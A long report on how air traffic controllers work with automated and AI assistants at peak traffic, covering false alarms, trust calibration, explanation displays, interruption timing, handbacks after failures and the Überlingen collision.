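Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the trade-off among professional operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. A computer system helped the crews with test procedures at several degrees of automation, and a valve failed to close during the scenario. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse, and their situation awareness seemed to improve. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

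Wickens and colleagues replied that a plant valve had failed, while the computer system that supported the operators kept working. It isn't surprising that a working assistant helps people deal with a broken valve. A test of the lumberjack effect has to remove the assistant or make it give wrong advice.

They also objected that the study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't show a trade-off between routine work and failures. Its measure of awareness, they argued, asked which plant parameters were important, which an expert might know without knowing whether a valve was open. They added that with eight crews in each condition, the study may have missed a real difference. They also pointed out that operators' ratings of their own experience did show more of the out-of-the-loop problem with the more automated versions, as the model predicts.

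The first objection seems decisive, and it applies equally to traffic control. A thunderstorm or a broken-down train makes the controller's work harder, but the automation still works. Balfe and colleagues reported a railway experiment in which automation reduced workload during disruption too. That is encouraging about disruption, but we can't infer from it how signallers would cope with automation that sets the wrong routes.

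Still, the critics have a point about evidence. In a separate exchange about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers can't deduce performance in complex systems from experiments on simple ones. Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still an open question whether the effect applies in complex real work, though others, such as Johnson (2025), treat it as established. For a new air traffic assistant, it would be safer to assume that the effect exists and measure its size by making the assistant fail in a simulator.

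### A detector that is right 99% of the time

Controllers can also rely on an assistant too little. The best-known cause is frequent false alarms. Conflict detectors, like triggers for overload, give many false alarms because the events they are meant to detect are rare.

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 10 of which will lose separation unless someone acts. It is right 99% of the time, both for real conflicts and for harmless pairs. On average, it sounds an alarm for 9.9 of the 10 real conflicts and for 1% of the 9,990 harmless pairs, or about 100. So about 100 of its roughly 110 alarms are false.

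In general, the share of alarms that are true is

ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of pairs in conflict, s the share of conflicts that the detector catches and f the share of harmless pairs that set it off. The next table keeps s at 99% and f at 1%.

| Real conflicts among all pairs | True alarms per 10,000 pairs | False alarms per 10,000 pairs | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
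| 1 in 100 | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 1 in 500 | 20 | 100 | 83% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 99% |

A designer could make the detector less sensitive. If it raised false alarms for only 0.1% of harmless pairs but caught 90% of real conflicts, the controller in the first example would get 9 true alarms and 10 false ones. This detector would be far more pleasant to work with, but it would miss one conflict. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely she is to find the conflict herself, and she is less likely to find it if she has come to depend on the alarm.

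At traffic peaks, false alarms increase faster than the number of aircraft. Going from eight aircraft to ten increases traffic by 25% but the number of pairs by 61%. If every pair were equally likely to set off a false alarm, there would also be 61% more false alarms, just when the controller has less time to look into each one.

### What false alarms do to controllers

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the true ones. In a 2009 study, Christopher Wickens and colleagues looked for this effect in recordings of real traffic around 495 conflict alerts at American en-route centres. About 45% of the alerts were false, with rates at individual centres ranging from 28% to 58%.

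Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. They had often already changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They seem to have known which alerts mattered because they were following the traffic themselves.

This is good news about today's alarms, but it may not apply to a controller who shares traffic with an assistant. If she hasn't been following the assistant's aircraft, she has less information to judge whether an alert about one of them is false. She would have to investigate more alerts or guess more often, so the same false alarm rate could do more harm than it does now.

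Managers can respond badly to false alarms too. On Guam, the FAA had restricted a system that warned controllers when an aircraft was too low, because it gave so many unnecessary warnings. In 1997 a Korean Air jet approaching the island's airport flew into a hill, killing more than 220 people. The crew's errors were the main cause, but without the restriction the system could have warned the controller in time.

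Controllers also miss true warnings without deciding to ignore them. At Tokyo's Haneda airport in January 2024, a warning blinked on a display because a coast guard aircraft was on the runway where an airliner was about to land. The controllers didn't notice the warning, and the two aircraft collided, killing five of the six people on the coast guard aircraft.

*Vigilant Air Traffic Control* describes an attempt to detect such lapses from the controller's eye movements. Its best model sorted responses to visual warnings into four types, including correct detections and several kinds of failure, with 74% accuracy. Gaze therefore contains useful information, but a system that is wrong about a quarter of the time would produce many false alarms. A simpler use of eye tracking would be to repeat a warning with a sound if the controller hasn't looked at it.

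### Leaving the choice to the controller

Controllers need calibrated trust, meaning they rely on an assistant as much as its reliability in the situation justifies. One way to support this is to let the assistant find conflicts and check possible solutions while the controller chooses among them.

The 2014 analysis supports this approach, subject to the weakness already described. In its results, each increase in automation seemed to make performance after a failure somewhat worse, which doesn't support the popular rule that a medium degree of automation is best. Keeping the choice with the controller reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

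Consent mode may not leave the choice with the controller, because the assistant has already chosen and she can click without thinking about alternatives. She would be more involved if the software marked which altitudes were free and she picked one. In the example with the missing clearance, though, the software would wrongly mark 31,000 feet as free, so she would still need her own picture of the traffic.

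This remedy also gives up some of the time an assistant saves at peak traffic. A sensible compromise might be to let the assistant make decisions where a mistake would be harmless or easy to reverse, and leave those that separation depends on to the controller. CODA's policy divides decisions roughly this way.

### Taking turns

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, which keeps their skills in use and may also improve their monitoring afterwards. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, it is well established in experiments that returning control to the operator at intervals can prevent complacency. The paper's computer model of human performance reproduces this effect, as well as the finding that people monitor automation differently when its reliability varies.

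But alternation doesn't seem to improve everything. In *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, 30 people controlled a simulated process while also watching a gauge. They worked at one of five levels of automation, and the share of time spent under automation ranged from none to all. This share had little effect on situation awareness or performance compared with the level of automation, but it strongly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge.

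The two results are compatible if manual periods make people check more without giving them a much better understanding of the situation. The results also suggest that manual periods add work, so a controller should have hers before a peak rather than at the busiest moment. Perhaps the best time is in the moderate traffic half an hour earlier, when she can also build up a picture of the aircraft that will still be there during the peak.

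### Practising with failures

In the plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues, participants who experienced failures of the diagnostic program during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards than the others did. This is direct evidence for a simple remedy, but it comes from 24 people in a laboratory, tested soon after training. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 analysis trained people this way, so the losses measured after a failure might be smaller among people who had such training.

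Staged failures belong in a simulator. Bainbridge warned against making a live system fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In a simulator, an instructor can have the assistant work from an outdated clearance or stay silent about a conflict, and then show the controller what she could have noticed. Training should also include long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, so that trainees don't learn to expect failures more often than they occur on real shifts.

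Training alone isn't enough. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend Bainbridge's argument by saying that the remedies her successors favour, including training, procedures and better design, can also make a problem worse. For example, an air traffic service might require controllers to verify every proposal. At 19 seconds each, 50 proposals would take up about 16 minutes of the busiest hour. Controllers would probably start approving proposals without really checking them, and the service would still record them as verified.

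### Showing how sure the assistant is

Knowing an assistant's overall accuracy doesn't help a controller much in judging any one proposal. If 10 of 200 proposals are wrong, a controller who trusts the assistant will miss all 10, and checking every proposal at 19 seconds each would take about 63 minutes.

Now suppose the assistant labels 20 proposals as uncertain, and 9 of the 10 errors are among them. By checking only those 20, the controller can find all 9 in a little over 6 minutes. Confidence ratings can make checking feasible at peak traffic, provided they separate good proposals from bad ones.

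In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied 30 pilots using a simulated aid for dealing with aircraft icing. Pilots who saw how the aid's confidence changed over time used its advice more appropriately and had fewer stalls than those who knew only its overall reliability. The pilots were trained and the situation was urgent, so this is among the more relevant evidence for controllers.

The main danger is a wrong proposal with a high confidence rating. In the example with the missing clearance, the software's calculation may be sound for the data it has, so it would report high confidence, and a controller who checks only uncertain proposals would approve the descent. Because a confidence rating covers only the uncertainty that designers have modelled, such as wind or climb rates, it can't account for a radio call the software never received. Controllers would also need to know which kinds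 of information the software lacks.

Better displays can also help controllers find errors. In *Integrated Automation Enhances Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection Performance Under Free Flight*, Parasuraman and Metzger (2005) were concerned that data link messages would draw controllers' eyes away from the radar in heavy traffic. They tested an integrated conflict aid designed to make its predictions clearer and reduce visual searching, and it improved conflict detection. This matters for projects that rely on data link, such as DLR's.

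### Assistants that learn

Most of these experiments used automation that followed fixed rules. Assistants based on machine learning or language models raise the same problems and some new ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, points out that such systems are often opaque and that their performance can change over time. A controller might spend a year learning where an assistant is weak, but an update could then replace those weaknesses with others, leaving her with a level of trust suited to the old version.

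According to Gaube and colleagues, a person can catch an AI system's errors only if the errors are detectable, the person can identify them, and the available interventions work. The missing clearance is not detectable unless the display shows which altitude the assistant is using for the other aircraft. At peak traffic, a controller may also notice the error too late to correct it. The researchers add that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet fully understood, and that people can introduce their own errors when they override a system.

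A trial of a new assistant should therefore count correct proposals that controllers reject as well as errors that they miss. Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. A controller who catches 8 of the errors but also rejects 2% of the correct proposals rejects about 28 proposals, of which only 8 are wrong. Replacing them by hand at 45 seconds each takes her 21 minutes. The extra work is worthwhile if the errors would have caused a loss of separation and she can spread the work over a day, but not if most of the rejections fall in the busiest hour.

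## What should the assistant show or say when time is short?

Any displayed information that helps a controller catch an AI assistant's errors also takes time to read. The assistant can show what it is doing, why, and what it will do next, but at a traffic peak the controller needs some of this more than the rest.

### What, next and why

Suppose an assistant descends an aircraft from 35,000 feet to 33,000 so that it passes below another one. The aircraft's label has room to show the descent to 33,000 feet. The plan to hold that altitude until the two have passed, then climb back, is almost as short. The controller needs both at once, or she may send one of her own aircraft to 33,000 feet.

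The full explanation for the descent could fill several screens with predicted paths and rejected alternatives. The controller immediately needs to know only which other aircraft prompted the descent, what altitude the assistant assumes for that aircraft, and how far apart the two will pass.

Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tried this kind of short explanation by having controllers watch Project Bluebird's agents, Hawk and Falcon, in a simulator and comment aloud. The display marked the "relevant aircraft", those that limited what the agent could do with a selected flight, and listed recent instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the complete plans.

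The markings helped controllers diagnose mistakes. In one case, Hawk had treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. Falcon's full plans were also useful, but one comment described them as "a lot to interpret", even though the people reading them were only watching. A controller handling ten aircraft would have less time to read them. These findings are preliminary.

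More detailed explanations can wait until afterwards. Kent and colleagues built a replay tool for their agent Mallard that lets controllers and instructors move back and forth through a run and see how solving one conflict led to another. They consider this much detail an unnecessary burden in routine operations. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), on the digital twin of British airspace, also advises against showing an assessor every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time. It gives an example of a much shorter explanation, in which the agent turned aircraft A because of a predicted loss of separation with B, and would have left A alone if B had been 1,000 feet higher.

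### Solutions that resemble the controller's own

An assistant might have less to explain if it proposed what the controller would have done anyway. Researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for this match between how the software and the individual controller solve problems.

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment run with Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first solved conflicts by hand. Weeks later they worked the same traffic with advice they believed came from automation. They didn't recognise the scenarios because the researchers had rotated them and renamed the entry and exit points. In fact, half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half replayed a colleague's different but workable one.

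The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They took an average of 4.9 seconds to respond to their own and 5.9 seconds to respond to their colleagues'. Saving a second per proposal helps little at peak traffic. The higher acceptance rate matters more, because a controller who rejects a proposal has spent time reading it and still has to solve the conflict.

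Traffic complexity made about as much difference as conformance. Controllers accepted 74.6% of all advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simpler traffic. They may have valued help more when they were busy, or checked it less carefully. The experiment can't show which, because all the advice was workable.

### Why would controllers reject their own solutions?

The controllers still rejected about a quarter of their own solutions (61 of 256), according to *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's summary of the follow-up project. One possible explanation is prejudice against machines.

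Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, tested this with five experienced Swedish controllers, attributing the advice to a human controller in one session and to automation in the other. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, which left almost no room for a difference in acceptance. In questionnaires, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although both sets were the same. Some also admitted to accepting advice they disagreed with. This hints at prejudice, but five people are far too few to confirm it or rule it out.

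Inconsistency is a more plausible explanation. The five controllers and nine trainees, all Swedish, each solved the same conflict four times in disguised form. Ten of them were consistent all four times by at least one of four definitions. For example, seven always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other one, but only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. A replay of one earlier solution may therefore not be what the controller would choose today.

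The nine trainees also received replayed advice. They accepted 14 of 18 solutions based on their own and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. The difference is in the same direction as the Shannon result, but a difference of two solutions could easily be due to chance.

### MAHALO's test of matching and explaining

The European project MAHALO asked whether an assistant should match the controller or explain itself. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. They analysed data from 32 of them (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden).

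The advice came in three versions. One followed the individual controller's habits, one followed the group's habits, and the third was optimised without regard to either. The display also had three levels of explanation. The lowest showed only the proposed heading, the middle one added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and the highest added text that included the solution's target separation.

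The benefits of matching were inconsistent:

| Simulation | Conflict | Advice that controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | A | Optimised, over personal and group |
| Italy | B | No overall difference |
| Sweden | A | Personal and optimised, over group |
| Sweden | B | Personal and group, over optimised |

Weak personal versions may be part of the reason. The software couldn't learn a stable model from so few examples, so the researchers built each version from patterns in a controller's repeated solutions. The optimised advice also came earlier in Italy than in Sweden. It kept the aircraft fairly close together in Italy, at 6.6 nautical miles in conflict A, but aimed for more than 10 in Sweden, about twice the minimum. Controllers generally responded better when the separation was close to the one they preferred. Letting each controller set a preferred separation might therefore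 be enough, and is much easier than modelling a whole style.

More explanation had no overall effect on agreement, and in some cases lowered it. In Italy's conflict B, agreement with the group advice rose as the display gave more explanation, but agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. Westin and colleagues think the extra detail helped controllers see that the assistant was aiming for a different distance than they wanted.

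An explanation should also help a controller reject unsuitable advice, so lower agreement isn't necessarily a failure. But MAHALO measured responses to solutions that were meant to work, so it doesn't show whether explanations help controllers catch dangerous ones. Each run also contained a single planned conflict, and the simulator paused after the response for ratings, so the task differed from reading an explanation while three pilots are calling.

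*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), which sets out the project's guidelines, says that a controller in a time-critical situation generally wants any workable solution, and that the assistant need only show the resulting separation with it. It recommends keeping fuller explanations mainly for disagreements, such as when the controller asks why the assistant proposed something. This is sensible, although it rests partly on feedback from controllers and workshops. The paper also concludes that personalised advice with little explanation works best, which seems too strong given the mixed results in the table.

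### What copying costs

An assistant that proposes what the controller would have done saves her some work but doesn't improve the solution. It may also repeat her mistakes, as Westin, Borst and Hilburn acknowledge.

Suppose a controller and an assistant each overlook a relevant aircraft in 2% of their solutions. If their errors are independent, both overlook it in 0.04% of cases. If the assistant has learned the controller's habits so well that it overlooks the same aircraft she does, both overlook it in 2% of cases. Real errors are rarely fully independent, since some traffic is hard for everyone, but an assistant trained to imitate one person is much less useful as a second opinion.

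Westin warns that matching advice to a controller's own style can raise acceptance regardless of how well the system performs, which at a peak would add to the automation bias discussed earlier. Personalisation also creates difficulties at handover, because the next controller on shift may inherit flights that an assistant has arranged in someone else's style.

Cocchioni and colleagues therefore recommend that the assistant look for the best solution instead of making imitation its main aim. It would adjust that solution to the controller's preferences where that is safe, and explain any departure from them. Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested another approach, in which the assistant starts close to the controller's habits and moves away from them as trust grows. They didn't test this approach, and it would change the assistant's behaviour just as the controller was learning to predict it.

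### Heat maps for experts and students

A diagram can show why a solution works without making anyone read text. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) tested one with 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. An algorithm searched for ways to resolve a conflict. A plain display showed only the best solution it had found, with the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The other was a heat map of the many paths the algorithm had explored. Green areas showed where an aircraft could safely go, and red areas showed where it would come within 7 nautical miles of another.

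| Measure | Effect of the heat map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Workload, from brain signals | Lower | 0.034 |
| Willingness to use the tool, from questionnaires | Higher | 0.048 |
| Acceptance, from brain signals | No significant difference | 0.070 |
| Expected benefit to one's own work, from questionnaires | No significant difference | 0.620 |

The first two results are only just significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the choice of display accounted for less than 2% of the variation in workload. The study had 21 participants, so these results are weak evidence.

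The interviews are more useful for deciding what to show on a busy screen. Students liked the heat map, but the experts preferred the plain display. They worried that the colours would clutter the screen, hide important information and hold their attention for too long. Participants thought the heat map was better suited to training and planning, where people have time to study it. Both groups most valued being able to call up the tools on demand in difficult traffic. However, the questionnaires showed no sign that the heat map affected the experts' willingness differently from the students'. The experts may have found it informative but still not wanted it on screen at peak traffic.

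### Where to put the messages

Where a message appears also affects how long a controller looks away from the traffic. Böhm and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center compared two ways for a digital controller to present its requests. One used electronic flight strips, with a text box for the planned action and buttons to accept or decline it. The other used a separate display with a copy of the radar picture, a short description of the problem and buttons.

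They had also designed a version based mainly on speech, but dropped it after a workshop with ten experts because the sounds disturbed the controller's concentration. A controller already listens and talks to pilots for much of the hour, so a spoken message from the assistant competes with the radio, and it can't be skimmed. But participants found a short signal tone useful because it drew their attention without making them follow a sentence.

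The four controllers and six other experts in the test described earlier used both visual designs in three situations: a conflict, an emergency and a request for a direct route. The table compares how quickly they settled requests with each design and how many changes to the traffic picture they noticed afterwards.

| | Flight strips | Separate display |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze changes per request | 2.9 | 1.2 |
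| Time to settle a request | 19.6 s | 18.9 s |
| Changes noticed, all situations | 67% | 63% |
| Changes noticed, conflict | 100% | 88% |
| Changes noticed, emergency | 44% | 63% |
| Changes noticed, direct route | 56% | 38% |
| Rating out of 10 | 5.5 | 6.6 |

Böhm and colleagues take the smaller number of gaze changes as a sign that participants understood the separate display better. This is plausible, since that display had its own copy of the traffic picture. But handling times were nearly the same, so participants may have looked away from the main radar once for a long time instead of several times briefly. One long look away could be worse at peak traffic.

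Participants missed about a third of the changes with either design. The kinds of changes differed across the three situations, so the rates don't show that direct routes are inherently harder to follow. With ten participants, the differences between the designs are only tendencies.

Many participants would have preferred a third arrangement, with the requests on the main radar display, so that they wouldn't have to look away at all. The Center has kept developing the interface with working controllers from Germany and Austria. Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues (2025), in *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, report that controllers found a working prototype easier to use than earlier versions, but we can't infer from ease of use in a workshop how many changes they would miss.

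### Keeping a shared picture

The assistant also needs some idea of what the controller intends. If each plans to use 33,000 feet for a different aircraft, one of them has to make a new plan. *Synergies in the Skies* (Gerdes et al., 2025) proposes a way for a digital controller to infer the human's picture of the traffic, using Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

For perception, software finds the points where flights usually crossed in past traffic. From these it derives the network of routes actually flown, which can differ from the published network because controllers often give shortcuts. For comprehension, it compares current traffic with several such networks and selects the closest match. It also scores each junction's complexity from pairs of flights that pass within five minutes of each other, giving crossing paths more weight than paths in the same direction. For projection,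 it generates possible new routes and compares their conflict risk, their complexity and how closely they follow the selected network.

Gerdes and colleagues demonstrated this on real early-morning traffic over northern Germany, to which they added conflicts. Two flights, five minutes apart, were each going to conflict with the same third aircraft. The software calculated three routes for each flight: a short one, one similar to the original, and one that followed the controllers' usual network. The short routes were the most complex and the furthest from the network. The software chose the network route for one flight and the route similar to the original for the other.

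A controller could probably predict these choices more easily than the shortest routes, so she would have less to read. The method would also show the options on her display so she could choose one, and the digital controller would decide if she didn't. This suits peak traffic, provided she can still see which route it picked.

However, the demonstration involved no controllers, and Gerdes and colleagues had yet to run a planned trial with ten of them. Past traffic also shows controllers' habits rather than their current intentions. The software might correctly predict that a controller will give a flight the usual shortcut, but it can't take into account that she has just promised a pilot a climb unless she enters the promise or the software can interpret the radio call. Because the assistant follows controllers' usual routes, it also has some of the drawbacks of copying controllers.

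### When to interrupt

Even a clear message can arrive at a bad moment. Gerdes and colleagues assume that a controller whom system requests keep bringing back to a flight may end up with more work than if she had handled it alone, because she has to rebuild her picture of it each time. An assistant can reduce this extra work by ranking, delaying or grouping its messages. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from outside traffic control.

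**The assistant should rank messages by how soon the controller must start acting on them.** In the earlier example, software detects three conflicts within 90 seconds. Suppose the controller needs 19 seconds to check a solution, the pilot may take 2 minutes to answer by data link, and the aircraft needs another minute to move out of the way. The controller must then start at least 3 minutes and 19 seconds before the loss of separation.

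| Conflict | Detected at | Loss of separation at | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 0:00 | 8:00 | 4:41 |
| Climbing | 0:40 | 4:40 | 1:21 |
| Catching up | 1:30 | 7:30 | 4:11 |

The climb should therefore come first, although the crossing conflict appeared earlier. In practice she would need extra time, because she might reject the solution and have to find another. Support for ranking is mostly expert opinion. Participants in the German interface test wanted the priority action highlighted more clearly. Böhm and colleagues also cite research in favour of alerts graded by urgency, but they didn't compare ranked messages with unranked ones.

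**Less urgent messages can wait.** The assistant could hold its message about the crossing conflict until the controller has dealt with the climb and the radio is quiet. Some predicted conflicts will also disappear in the meantime. In a 2008 study of computer tasks such as programming, Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey found that people were less frustrated and reacted faster when software held notifications until a natural break. In Daniel McFarlane's 2002 experiment with a simple video game, players generally did best when they could choose when to deal with an interruption, but immediate interruption was better when a prompt response mattered most. An assistant could apply both findings by marking the crossing conflict silently on the radar and adding a tone only as the latest time to start resolving it approaches.

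It is less clear whether advice should come before or after the controller forms her own view. *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI* (2026), a general theory of explanation, cites evidence that giving advice after a person makes their own assessment reduces anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Cocchioni and colleagues, however, recommend giving it before the controller decides. Earlier advice seems better for routine choices at a peak because it saves more work, although later advice gives a more independent check.

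**The assistant should group messages that belong together.** If each message takes 10 seconds to handle and the controller needs 5 more to pick up her previous task, three separate messages take 45 seconds and a group of three takes 35. The saving is larger if the messages concern the same aircraft, because she has to find it only once. But a group also occupies her for 30 seconds without a break, so the assistant should let her stop partway through. This recommendation has the weakest evidence. In a 2019 experiment by Nicholas Fitz and colleagues, people who received their phone notifications in three batches a day felt more attentive and productive, but a phone message can usually wait for hours. The assistant can group a controller's messages only if the most urgent one can wait for the rest.

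## What happens when the assistant fails or hands traffic back at the peak?

The most urgent message is a handback, in which the assistant returns aircraft or tasks to the controller. This may happen because the assistant has met a problem it can't solve or has stopped working.

A failure is hardest to recover from if the air traffic service has raised the sector's declared capacity because the assistant shares the work. The sector then holds more aircraft than the service has approved a controller to handle alone, and those aircraft keep flying while the controller catches up.

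### Three aircraft at once

In the earlier example, the executive handles 50 aircraft an hour and the assistant controls a third of them. She is busy 62.5% of the time, including monitoring. If the assistant stops, she is busy 83% of the time. She has to take over about three of the ten aircraft in her sector. She has been watching them, but she hasn't planned their paths or given them instructions.

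Suppose the controller is already busy 83% of the time when she has to take over three aircraft from the assistant. For each one, she needs 20 seconds to work out where it is going, what the assistant last told it to do and which other aircraft it will meet. That adds a minute of work, but she has only 10 spare seconds in each minute, so she needs 6 minutes to fit it around her other tasks. If she needs 40 seconds per aircraft, it takes 12 minutes, and all three will have left the sector by then.

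A short-term conflict alert gives the controller at most 2 minutes' warning. Even if two aircraft won't lose separation for another 4 minutes, she can't rely on spare moments to do the work. She can drop everything else and spend the full minute she needs, but 50 seconds of other work then builds up, and clearing it takes 5 minutes.

All this assumes that the service has left traffic at 50 aircraft an hour. A controller can handle 42 aircraft an hour without the assistant, or 56 with it, before reaching the 70% threshold for overload. If managers raise the limit to 56, a controller whose assistant fails will be busy for 93% of the hour. At the 75 aircraft an hour implied by DLR's 125% figure, she would have 75 minutes of work every hour without the assistant.

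Managers can't reduce the traffic quickly. Even if the neighbouring sectors immediately cut the inflow from 56 to 42 aircraft an hour, the number in the sector takes 12 minutes to fall from about 11 to 8, and the neighbours have to hold the aircraft they don't send on. Diedrich's open questions about DLR's digital controller include how a service should deal with the extra capacity when the system that provided it fails completely.

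### Stops, silent errors and limits

If the assistant stops completely, that is at least easy to notice. The controller knows that she is now responsible for every aircraft, even if she doesn't yet know much about them.

When the assistant fails silently, it doesn't alert the controller by handing traffic back, so she has to discover the problem herself. For example, it might keep issuing sensible-looking instructions based on an altitude that is two minutes out of date. Complacency makes her less likely to notice.

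An assistant working as designed can also reach its limits, and this tends to happen in traffic that is hard for the human too. Suppose the assistant returns 2% of its flights in ordinary hours and 20% during thunderstorms, which affect 5% of hours. Its average is then only 2.9%, but about a third of all handbacks happen during storms. If it handles a third of 50 aircraft an hour, it returns one flight every three hours in good weather and more than three an hour in a storm, when pilots are also asking the controller for new routes.

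Failures can also spread between systems. Diedrich cites a European project in which Erik Hollnagel and colleagues distinguished faults that stay within one system, faults that reach the systems directly connected to it, and faults that reach every system connected to it, even indirectly. If the assistant and the conflict alarm use the same radar data, one fault could disable both, leaving the controller without the alarm just as she takes over the aircraft.

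### Überlingen

The 2002 collision over Überlingen is the best-documented case of a controller working with several degraded systems, although it did not involve an AI assistant or a traffic peak. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigator BFU, describes a quiet night at the Zurich control centre, which was responsible for that part of German airspace. One of the two controllers had gone to rest, a practice that management had tolerated for years. The other was working at two adjacent workstations with different radio frequencies and map scales.

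The controller was handling three aircraft: a Boeing 757 cargo jet and a Tupolev airliner, both at 36,000 feet on crossing routes, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen airport. Technicians were changing the sector layout, so the radar was in a fallback mode without the visual conflict alert. The controller did not know this, and nothing on the display indicated it. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were off, and a fault in the backup line kept him from coordinating the Airbus with Friedrichshafen.

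The audible alarm still worked, but it sounded only when aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. The visual alert normally appeared two minutes earlier. That night it would have come about two and a half minutes before the collision, well before the controller noticed the conflict.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A controller in Karlsruhe gets an alert, tries to phone Zurich and can't get through |
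| 43 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | Collision-avoidance equipment commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 32 | The audible alarm sounds in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller misses the message |

The Boeing's pilots followed the equipment's instructions and the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller's, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot questioned the descent twice. The controller saw that the Tupolev was descending and turned back to the Airbus, whose crew had already called him twice.

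### Two instructions for one aircraft

The equipment, TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), works independently of controllers. When two equipped aircraft are about to collide, their units coordinate opposite manoeuvres and instruct each crew to fly one.

Either the controller's instruction or TCAS could have prevented the collision on its own. EUROCONTROL simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet when the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so the controller's late instruction would have kept them more than 1,000 feet apart if the Boeing had stayed level. But the controller did not know what TCAS had commanded, and those commands were generated without regard to his instruction.

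The BFU found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Three months after the accident, the investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS regardless of any contrary instruction. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) states that this is now the rule. Once a pilot reports a TCAS manoeuvre, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the manoeuvre is over. The investigators also wanted aircraft to send TCAS commands to controllers' displays automatically, because in this case the radio report came 23 seconds late and the controller missed it.

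The equipment changed more slowly. TCAS can reverse its commands if one aircraft does the opposite of what it should, but the version then in use could not do so while the two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other in altitude. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) names this flaw as a contributory factor at Überlingen. Engineers had developed a correction before the accident, but the version that includes it did not become mandatory in Europe until December 2015.

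A clear rule has not produced reliable behaviour either. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined radar recordings from the core of European airspace and found that pilots often did not fly TCAS commands correctly. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice by the controllers' international federation, IFATCA, reports that pilots in the EUROCONTROL study followed 38% of the commands correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. Compliance was markedly better a few seconds later, but pilots still flew almost a third of the commands incorrectly. Many newer Airbus aircraft can fly the manoeuvre automatically, so their pilots don't have to choose between two instructions.

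An assistant that partly fails could create the same conflict of authority. In one of Diedrich's scenarios, DLR's digital controller loses the module that handles altitudes. The human could then set the altitudes while the software continues to steer. Experts in his workshop found this confusing, and only one of seven ranked this option first. Four preferred that the human take over all the aircraft. That means more work, but it makes sense because a turn and a climb that are each safe may not be safe together.

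### How long does a handback take?

Researchers have measured parts of a handback better than the whole. Controllers took an average of 26 seconds (standard deviation 28 seconds) to accept an aircraft in an ordinary handover from a colleague, according to figures Diedrich collected from earlier studies. Controllers expect these flights, so an unexpected handback could easily take longer.

The handback was gentler in NASA's simulations of automated separation, such as the one in *A Controller-in-the Loop Simulation of Ground-Based Automated Separation Assurance*, because the software kept working and returned only the conflicts it couldn't solve. It was gentler still in the Maastricht simulation, where the controllers chose when to take flights back.

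People can also accept control faster than they can fully regain it. In a 2014 driving simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over from automation. Controllers may need longer, since a driver has only one vehicle to understand and can see the road.

Diedrich's thesis for DLR estimates how early a digital controller should begin to return two aircraft in conflict. He added up published times for each step:

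| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The controller notices the alarm | 3.1 s |
| She decides what to do | 2.0 s |
| She instructs the pilot by radio | 10.85 s |
| The pilot responds and the aircraft completes the manoeuvre | 151.3 s |
| Margin, so that all this ends before a short-term conflict alert | 120 s |
| **Total** | **287.25 s** |

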